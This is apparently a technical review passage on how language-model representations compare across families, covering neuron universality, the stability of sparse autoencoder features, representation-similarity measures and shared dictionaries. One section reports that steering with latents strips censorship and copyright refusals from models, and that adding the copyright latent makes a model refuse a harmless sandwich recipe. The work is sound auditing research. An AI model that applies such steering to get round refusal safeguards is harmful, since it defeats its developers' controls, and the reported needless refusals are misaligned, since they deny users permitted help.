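In model A, one neuron tracks formality and the other tracks tense. Model B's activations are the same four points rotated by 45 degrees. The distance between any two texts is the same in both models, so RSA gives a perfect score, and a linear probe for formality would work equally well in either. But neither of model B's neurons tracks formality or tense alone, and each one's correlation with each of model A's neurons has an absolute value of only 0.71.

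The mismatch grows with the number of neurons. If a rotation evenly mixes n uncorrelated, equally variable neurons, the best correlation between individual neurons in the two models falls to 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons. Two models can therefore have identical spaces, and score high when those spaces are compared, even if their individual neurons match poorly.

### Universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested whether neurons match across five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. Models that also differ in data or architecture should match less well, so the amount of matching among these five is a rough upper limit for comparisons between families.

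They ran all five models on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. Some correlation would appear even if individual neurons had no special status, so they also replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them and repeated the search. The score for neuron i is its excess correlation:

excess(i) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture]

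If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.2, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, although they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

Only 1,253 of the model's 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia 160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small, a difference that surprised the researchers. Neurons with a good match in one model usually had one in all four, and matches tended to occur at a similar depth.

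Universal neurons are inactive on most text and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The activations of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights. Because training used weight decay, large weights suggest that a neuron is useful.

Many of the universal neurons have a clear interpretation:

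- Some respond to one letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.
- One responds almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.
- Some respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is.
- One responds to medical writing.
- One lowers the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, which would usually be a year.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with distinctive effects on the rest of the model. Some change how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Others change how much attention a head gives to the first token, which effectively switches the head on or off. This second group fits the account of attention sinks as a way for heads to do nothing.

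Most neurons had no close counterpart even in a model with the same design and data but a different random seed, so an unmatched neuron in Qwen is no reason to think that Qwen differs from Llama. The few that did match are better candidates for a comparison between families, but whether they appear in another developer's model still has to be tested.

### The seed baseline for SAE latents

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate these into latents, which could therefore match across models better than neurons do. But an SAE is also trained from a random initialization, so researchers first need to know whether two SAEs trained on the same model learn the same latents.

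Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random seeds differed. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which detect each latent, and once on the decoder vectors, which are the dictionary directions.

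A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, the share was only 30%.

Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, and this share fell only slowly as more SAEs were added. Some of these "orphan" latents have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the second SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10.

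The share also depends on how researchers build the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it, while longer training raised it. SAEs with the older ReLU activation function agreed more than those with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per token. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2, using ReLU and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

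A shared seed can hide this problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Another group had reported good matches between SAEs on adjacent layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose think those matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### Why a missing latent is weak evidence

The seed baseline for any comparison between families is the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on Llama and one on Qwen, and 70% of the Llama SAE's latents have no match in the Qwen SAE. This would not be evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs trained on Llama can also leave 70% of latents unmatched.

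The same problem affects claims about a single latent. Let r be the chance that a new SAE would recover the latent if the model had the feature. A model without the feature will never yield the latent, and a model with it will fail to yield it with probability 1 − r. If the researcher began by thinking it equally likely that Qwen has or lacks the feature, then after failing to find the latent, the probability that Qwen lacks it is

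1 / (1 + (1 − r))

With r = 0.30, the average for Llama, the probability rises only from 50% to 59%. With r = 0.95, it rises to 95%. This calculation assumes that an SAE on Qwen would recover the feature as reliably as a second SAE on Llama, which may not be true. But it does show that a researcher should train several SAEs on Llama and check that a latent recurs before calling it specific to Llama.

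### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent in an SAE reappears in SAEs trained with different seeds. They trained 96 such SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

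On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the shares in Pythia and Llama, but the dictionaries here are smaller and the criterion is looser, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. The rate varied widely between latents, with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs and about 10% in at most 5%.

The reconstruction depends mostly on the stable latents. When the researchers removed some of them, it became much worse, while removing four times as many unstable latents had only a small effect. They removed more of the unstable ones because those are active less often. Unstable latents also tend to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatically generated explanations but in only 11% of those for stable latents, which more often concern phrases or groups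 of related meanings.

The type of SAE makes a considerable difference, as the table shows for four of the versions they tested on GPT-2. The second column gives the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE type (average active latents) | Variation reproduced | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (62) | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (64) | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
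| JumpReLU (58) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (64) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these four rows, the SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately have fewer stable latents. A comparison between model families would therefore have no single baseline if it used a ReLU SAE for one model and a TopK SAE for the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space than stable ones do, and that the main directions of this subspace in one SAE also account well for the unstable latents in another. The subspace still has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so the agreement between SAEs is most informative for the few leading directions.

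An artificial dataset shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional vectors from 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, because a limited set of directions can describe points in a plane in many ways. Each SAE found the plane but divided it differently, much as models A and B do with the same two dimensions. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

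SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, had hardly any latents that were stable across seeds, but automatic interpretability tests could still give their latents high scores. A convincing explanation of a latent is therefore not enough to show that the model learned the feature. Stability across seeds is a better test, although it applies to one model at a time.

### Does more training data help?

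If SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features because they are undertrained, more data should increase the overlap. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models from different developers. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, and counted shared latents using Paulo and Belrose's definition.

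| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The share rose with more data in every row, but reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activations accurately long before its individual latents stabilize, so good reconstruction in two families does not guarantee that their latents are stable enough to compare.

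The study varied the amount of data, not the seed, so these percentages don't show how much SAEs with different seeds agree. The SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries, such as 1507 and 1507. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so this would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. SAEs with different seeds might agree less than the table suggests.

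More data probably cannot remove the disagreement entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

### Comparing the spaces of latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) accept that many individual latents will not match across models, but propose that the latents are still arranged in similar ways. For example, if the latent for "happy" is close to the one for "joyful" and far from the one for "Tuesday" in one model's SAE, the corresponding latents in another model's SAE should be arranged similarly.

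Their main comparisons pair Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair, they followed four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate them most.
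3. Where several latents have the same partner, remove the duplicates.
4. Compare the two sets of decoder directions and check the score against random pairings of the same latents.

They made the comparison with RSA and singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each set, finds the linear combinations of those directions that correlate best across the two sets, and averages the correlations.

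The highest scores came from middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. SVCCA can stretch some directions and shrink others to improve the fit, while RSA compares relative distances directly. The two dictionaries therefore seem to share many directions, but the distances between features are only loosely similar. In the Llama comparison, SVCCA was 0.3 at layer 25 of both models.

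Lan and colleagues also compared groups of latents with related meanings. The table gives SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairings in brackets.

| Group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
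| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions had the highest average over the two comparisons and nature the lowest. The Gemma score for countries was not significantly better than the scores for shuffled pairings. These rankings are uncertain because some groups are very small, and small groups score higher even when the pairing is random. The emotions group had only 24 latents in Pythia, compared with 228 for time.

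The filtering matters more for the overall conclusion. It typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% in the Llama comparison. The latents that remained had already passed a test of similarity, so their high scores are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Random pairings give the score expected from no correspondence. To judge how much of the remaining difference comes from the models, one would compare each score with the score for two SAEs trained on the same model.

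The models in each of these pairs also come from one developer and share a tokenizer, which the matching procedure requires because it compares activity token by token. The results therefore support similarity only between sizes and generations within a family. As evidence of similarity across families, Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found latents for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models come from three developers, but the finding covers only one small group of concepts with an obvious cyclical order. Jointly trained dictionaries offer a more direct way to compare two families.

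### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim about matching spaces. It holds that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Under the hypothesis, texts and images would both be partial views of the same world, and a capable enough model of either would recover that world's structure.

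The hypothesis predicts that models converge more as they become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives further predictions from it: if brains have the same representation of the world, then larger models, models trained on a wider range of tasks, and models that combine text with images should all resemble human brain activity more closely.

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and measured how often the two models agreed about which items are similar. Their measure is called mutual nearest neighbours:

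score = average over items of (neighbours in common / k)

For each item, the researcher finds the k most similar images according to the vision model and the k most similar captions according to the language model. With k = 10, if three of the ten images belong to the same items as three of the ten captions, the original item scores 0.3. Stronger language models scored higher, as the hypothesis predicts.

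This evidence about model families is indirect, because two language models could each agree somewhat better with a vision model but on different items. The measure also compares only how the models arrange whole inputs, so even a perfect score would not show that they have matching latents or circuits.

### A larger test with images and text

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was too coarse, because an item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 are the closest 1%. If the collection has no other sports cars, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a red sports car are whatever other vehicles it contains, so the two models appear to agree. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

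Repeating the comparison with collections of up to 15 million items lowered the score at k = 10 from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one common neighbour per item to about one for every 12 items. This is still far above chance. The score stayed stable when k grew with the collection to always cover the closest 1% of items. The text and image models therefore group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

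Koepke and colleagues also tested whether 55 newer language models continue the original trend, using several benchmarks to rank capability. When capability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' agreement with the vision model less accurately than their average agreement did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Agreement could also level off because the vision model stayed the same while the language models improved, although the researchers saw the same result with four sizes of that vision model.

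*Back into Plato's Cave* reports stronger evidence of convergence between models of the same kind. Pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Llama, still had scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. In a separate test on photograph captions, six language models from different families ordered the captions within each category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. The paper's criticism therefore applies to convergence between text and images. For text alone, its results suggest that the representation spaces of different families can match closely, at least for descriptions of pictures.

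A high score can have causes other than a shared model of reality. According to Koepke and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some standard measures vary with network size, and that correcting for this removes most of the evidence for global convergence. Agreement about near neighbours remained after the correction, but Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that study were also about 1% of the collection, so this agreement may be coarse too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar concern about spurious correlations and suggests the more modest hypothesis that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their data.

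Shared training text alone could produce this convergence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four models group concepts. Three reliably grouped related topics, but only Mistral reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings. Words on related topics often appear near each other in text, so this pattern fits learning from word co-occurrence better than convergence on meaning. The study covered only four models, so it doesn't settle the question.

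### Agreement between language models from eight families

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) is the most direct test across families. It compares 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Its main results cover the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

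CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X and Y are the two models' activations at the last token of each question, after subtracting the average, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, so it would be 1 for models A and B.

Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it, and the gap was large in nearly every pair of models. They conclude that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in general, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the split. The location of the split may also be unreliable, because when they applied such probes to other models, accuracy was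 66%, only three points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

The models were also more alike on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), the opposite of what one would expect if the similarity came from an accurate shared picture of the world. But the pattern was clear only for science and truthfulness questions. It was negligible for common-sense questions and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones.

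The results from untrained models are the most serious problem for claims of convergence. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so training made the models less alike by this measure. Some of the apparent convergence must therefore come from the questions and the basic design of transformers. For example, even an untrained network may separate long mathematics problems from short factual questions, because their tokens differ.

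CKA also has a bias that could contribute. If two sets of activations are unrelated random numbers that vary along D effective dimensions, their CKA over n questions is not zero but about

D / (D + n)

With 200 questions, the bias alone would give a score of 0.95 for 4,000 dimensions and 0.05 for 10. With all 800 questions, it would take about 5,100 dimensions to produce a score of 0.864. Nearly all of these models have fewer, so the bias cannot explain the whole result. Usama and Chang also found that untrained models scored higher than trained ones when they used mutual nearest neighbours (0.592 versus 0.435).

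The control makes raw similarity scores hard to interpret, but trained models may still share learned features. Two untrained models may score as similar because both respond to superficial properties of the input, while two trained models score lower overall but are similar partly in how they represent meaning. Comparing models on texts matched for length, format and vocabulary could separate these two kinds of similarity, because it would remove most of the superficial differences that untrained models respond to. The six models that ordered captions so similarly would be good candidates for this test, since captions that use the same words may have similar representations in any network.

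Usama and Chang predict that interpretability findings about how models process input will transfer between families, and that findings about reasoning in late layers will not. Their data do not test this, because CKA compares whole activation vectors and a mechanism may occupy only a small part of one. For example, Llama and Qwen both cancel massive activations in late layers, and this mechanism involves only a few coordinates.

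## Shared dictionaries, translated directions and features found in one model only

A dictionary trained on two models at once gives each latent a direction in each model, so unlike CKA and similar scores, it can show which features the models share. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this kind of dictionary, the crosscoder, in 2024. Published studies used it to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions until Jiralerspong and Bricken applied it to models with different architectures.

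### How a crosscoder joins two models

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. It processes a piece of text in three steps:

1. Each encoder computes a score for every latent from its own model's activation.
2. The crosscoder averages the two scores for each latent, keeps the highest averages and sets the rest to zero.
3. Each decoder multiplies the surviving averages by its own model's directions and adds up the results.

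Suppose a latent scores 6 in Llama and 4 in Qwen, for an average of 5. Multiplying this average by the latent's direction in each model, (1, 0) in Llama and (0, 0.8, 0.6) in Qwen, adds (5, 0) to Llama's reconstruction and (0, 4, 3) to Qwen's. The two models' vectors can therefore have different numbers of dimensions.

The lengths of a latent's two directions show which model relies on it more. With d(A) and d(B) for the directions, the relative norm is

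R = |d(A)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)|)

A value of 0.5 means the latent matters equally to both reconstructions, and a value of 1 means it matters only to model A's. Training favours values near 0.5 because the crosscoder can keep only a limited number of latents per token, and a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model's.

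Both activations also have to come from the same text, which is a problem when tokenizers differ. One tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together and pair the activations wherever the next tokens match. Where the tokens differ, the researchers add tokens to whichever side is shorter until both sides spell the same string, then pair the activations at the last token of each side. They would pair "1989" with "9", because the activation at "9" can include information from "198" through attention. This method fully aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts.

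*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to four models. Of the 4 million aligned positions, 93% were matches between single tokens. The procedure failed on nine of about 11,500 passages, seven because of words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script and two because of long strings of digits. Alignment is therefore a minor source of error for English text, but it may be less reliable for scripts that tokenizers break into fragments of characters.

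Jiralerspong and Bricken also excluded activation vectors more than twice as long as the median in the same batch. Qwen had vectors up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token. These vectors probably came from tokens with massive activations, so this crosscoder cannot show whether the two models represent such tokens similarly.

### One dictionary for four families

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary of 32,768 latents on four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They took the activations from about 85% of the way through each model, where none of the four has massive activations. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, as in a crosscoder, but keeps its own scores instead of using an average. Only the choice of active latents is common to all four. With a(m) for the list of scores from model m, the active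 latents are the 128 largest entries of

a(1)/|a(1)| + a(2)/|a(2)| + a(3)/|a(3)| + a(4)/|a(4)|

Dividing each list by its length gives the models equal influence. In a test without this step, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total because its activations are much larger than the other models'.

Training minimizes the error in using each model's scores to reconstruct its own activation and those of the other three models. Reconstructing the other models' activations pushes each latent to have the same meaning in all four models. For half of the training steps, the active latents depend on one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

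With one model running, SharedSAE reproduced an average of 80.3% of the variation in the activations. Separate SAEs for the four models reproduced 83.1%, so SharedSAE reproduced 96.6% as much as they did. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the models' activations with SharedSAE's reconstructions, the models' predictions were almost as good as with reconstructions from separate SAEs.

These results show that one dictionary can describe four models efficiently, but a given latent could still represent different things in different models if the decoder uses it differently for each.

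### Why each model should run alone

To test this, Ognev and colleagues measured how strongly each latent's activity correlates between two models over the same text. If all the models together determine which latents are active, the correlation can be high for a trivial reason. Suppose a latent is active in both models on the same share p of tokens. Its strength on those tokens has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and is unrelated between the models. The correlation over all tokens is then

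(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

With p = 1%, μ = 5 and σ = 1, the correlation is 0.96, even though the only thing that matches between the two models is which tokens the latent is active on, and the design forces that match. When each model runs alone, its own scores determine where the latent is active, so a high correlation is harder to get.

The ranking of the methods reverses depending on the test. Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with USAE and SPARC, two shared dictionaries that other researchers had developed for vision and multimodal models. USAE encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model and trains every model's decoder to reconstruct from the result. SPARC adds up the models' scores and makes one selection for all of them, without balancing their influence.

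| Dictionary | Variation reproduced, one model running | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, each model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| USAE | 76.0% | not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 83.1% | not applicable | 0.43 |

SharedSAE's correlation of 0.79 is 1.8 times that of separate SAEs whose latents the researchers matched after training. For a typical token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same 128 latents, compared with about 3 by chance.

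The zero correlations for SPARC and USAE make them look weaker than they are. Ognev and colleagues measured these correlations after shorter training runs than they used for the reconstruction figures, whereas SharedSAE had trained until it stopped improving. SPARC's median also includes many rarely active latents. When run separately, its four models still agreed on 49 of 128 latents on a typical token.

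Running each model alone removes the effect of joint selection, but some of the agreement still comes from training, because part of the objective was for the encoders to produce scores from which the other models could be reconstructed. In an earlier, smaller version, removing that part of the objective lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. It also reduced the overlap between the 50 positions where a latent is most active in each of the four models from 20 to 10.

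The separate SAEs give a cleaner comparison of the families, because nothing in their training encouraged their latents to match. On a smaller sample of text, the median correlation between best-matching latents was 0.45 for SAEs trained on two different models and 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds. The gap of 0.32 is much larger than the one Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba, perhaps because those two models share a tokenizer and training data, while these four families do not. The same-model figure comes from only one pair of SAEs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

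### Attaching new models

After training the dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. They first repeated the original training with three of the four models and attached the fourth. They then attached three models that had not been used in training.

| Attached model | Variation reproduced, relative to the model's own SAE |
|---|---|
| Each of the original four in turn (average) | 97.9% |
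| Qwen3.5 2B | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 100.6% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B, from Tencent | 101.0% |

The Qwen3.5 result is notable because three quarters of that model's layers have no ordinary attention. Values above 100% mean that the model's own SAE was not a true upper limit. Latents for the models left out of the original training correlated with those in the other three as strongly as if all four had been trained together.

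This is good evidence that the dictionary extends beyond its original four models, but the new encoder learned from latents selected using those models. The encoder works much like 32,768 linear probes trained together, so its success doesn't show whether the new model uses the information.

In practice, a shared dictionary lets researchers reuse a latent's name across models. Ognev and colleagues generated four names for each of 90 latents, one from the texts that activated it most in each model. For 88 of the latents, all four names described the same concept. They had chosen most of these latents partly because their activity correlated well between models, so the result doesn't describe the whole dictionary. In a separate sample of 100 latents, only 10.6% of the pairs of a shared name and a model passed a strict clarity test. The rates for separate SAEs were no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%.

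### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to find differences between models, for which the ordinary crosscoder's preference for shared latents is a disadvantage. In their comparison of Llama and Qwen, even the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so each still helped to reconstruct Qwen. They therefore divided the dictionary of 131,072 latents into three parts, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. They call the result a dedicated feature crosscoder. Its training objective is

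loss = ‖x(A) − y(A)‖² + ‖x(B) − y(B)‖² + 0.03 L

x(A) is model A's activation, and y(A) is its reconstruction from the shared latents and those reserved for A. The terms for B are defined the same way. L is an extra term that revives latents that have become inactive. Model B's error doesn't affect the latents reserved for A, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

One such crosscoder was trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and another on GPT-OSS 20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Each was trained with 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. Steering with some of the reserved latents had clear effects.

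| Model | Reserved latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions | propaganda-like answers | fuller answers on censored topics |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | the same | propaganda-like answers | less censorship |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | American exceptionalism | claims of American superiority | no interpretable effect |
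| GPT-OSS 20B | copyright refusal | copyright objections to harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | attempts to reproduce protected text |

When asked about 4 June 1989, for example, unsteered Qwen declined to answer. After the researchers subtracted the latent, it began to describe the political context of the time.

The DeepSeek result adds less evidence than a replication in an unrelated model would, because the DeepSeek model shares weights with Qwen3 8B. The copyright latent is in some ways the more impressive discovery, because the researchers had expected political differences from earlier work but did not know about GPT-OSS's copyright refusals until they found them with the crosscoder. When they subtracted this latent, the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the original, and its answers soon became incoherent. The latent therefore appears to control the refusal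 and not the model's memory of protected works.

This finding is compatible with the failure to find a single refusal direction in GPT-OSS, because a direction for copyright need not affect refusals of harmful requests.

### Scoring exclusivity

A reserved latent is exclusive by construction, whether or not the other model has an equivalent feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an outside test, so they developed an exclusivity score based on model stitching, which fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. To score a Llama latent, they:

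1. translate its direction into Qwen's space with the map
2. steer Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the translated one, at increasing strengths
3. ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5
4. subtract the rating from 6.

All the political latents and the copyright latent scored 5, meaning that the two models behaved completely differently. In further tests with 30 prompts each, steering with the main Qwen and Llama political latents strongly affected their own model and had almost no effect on the other. As a group, the reserved latents also scored higher than the most one-sided latents from an ordinary crosscoder.

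The score is better for screening latents than for proving that a feature exists in only one model. In a random sample of latents with a perfect 5, those apparently found only in Llama concern hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, while those apparently found only in Qwen include latents for leap years, Ubuntu installation commands and dowries. Both models surely represent all of these topics. A direction can still fail to transfer because the map is inaccurate, or because the other model spreads the same information over several directions.

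The judge's ratings are also noisy. When steered with a latent about floating islands, Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", and Claude rated the behaviours completely different. When steered with a latent about legal problems, Qwen produced similar repetition with some mentions of a "problem", and Claude rated the behaviours nearly identical.

### False positives with known answers

Researchers can count false positives only if they know which features are shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a toy setup with two artificial models and 2,048 artificial concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. The models shared most of the concepts, but about 2.5% existed only in the first model and another 2.5% only in the second. A random linear map and shift made the second model's directions different from the first's.

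The reserved design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts, but it usually had more false positives. Some of its supposedly exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others represented nothing identifiable. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one.

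In the real models, false positives are almost unavoidable because each model has about 6,550 reserved latents. If Qwen had 500 features that Llama lacked, training would still use the remaining latents for whatever reduced Qwen's error, including concepts that Llama also has. About 5,100 of Qwen's reserved latents and 4,100 of Llama's were active and had a clear interpretation, far more than the handful linked to a difference in behaviour. Latents for hacking instructions, sexual content and medical misinformation appeared in both models' reserved parts. The researchers acknowledge that most of the latents classified as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour.

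Repeated training runs help identify the more reliable findings. The researchers trained five crosscoders with reserved parts on Llama and Qwen, three of which differed only in their seeds. The latent for alignment with Communist Party positions appeared in all five, and the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Narrower latents, such as those about Hong Kong or Taiwan, appeared in only two.

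### How each design favours its own conclusion

SharedSAE's objective rewards latents that work in every model, while Jiralerspong and Bricken's design reserves a tenth of the dictionary for latents that work in only one model. The two methods give very different estimates of how much models share. Ognev and colleagues examined the latents that seemed most specific to one model and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in that model alone.

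Neither 0.07% nor 10% measures the share of features that are really exclusive to one model. The 10% is a setting the researchers chose. The 0.07% excludes rare features, because 19,190 of SharedSAE's 32,768 latents were active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens in every model, too few for Ognev and colleagues to classify them by model. A latent for Chinese political censorship would probably be rare in their corpus of educational English web pages. Ognev and colleagues also studied small base models, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken studied larger models after post-training, and post-training could itself create political and copyright behaviours.

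Too little text can also make latents look specific to one model. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 SharedSAE latents looked that way. With 100,000 tokens, 305 of them still did, 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest were too rare to classify.

Several checks depend less on these design choices:

- Matching separately trained SAEs puts no pressure on the models to agree or differ, and two SAEs on one model provide the baseline.
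- A linear map between two models' raw activations needs no dictionary. For the four small models, such maps reproduced 61% of the variation in the target's activations on average.
- Asking both models the same questions without steering shows whether their behaviour differs at all. It does for the censored topics and for copyright, but not for most of the safety topics that appeared in the reserved parts.

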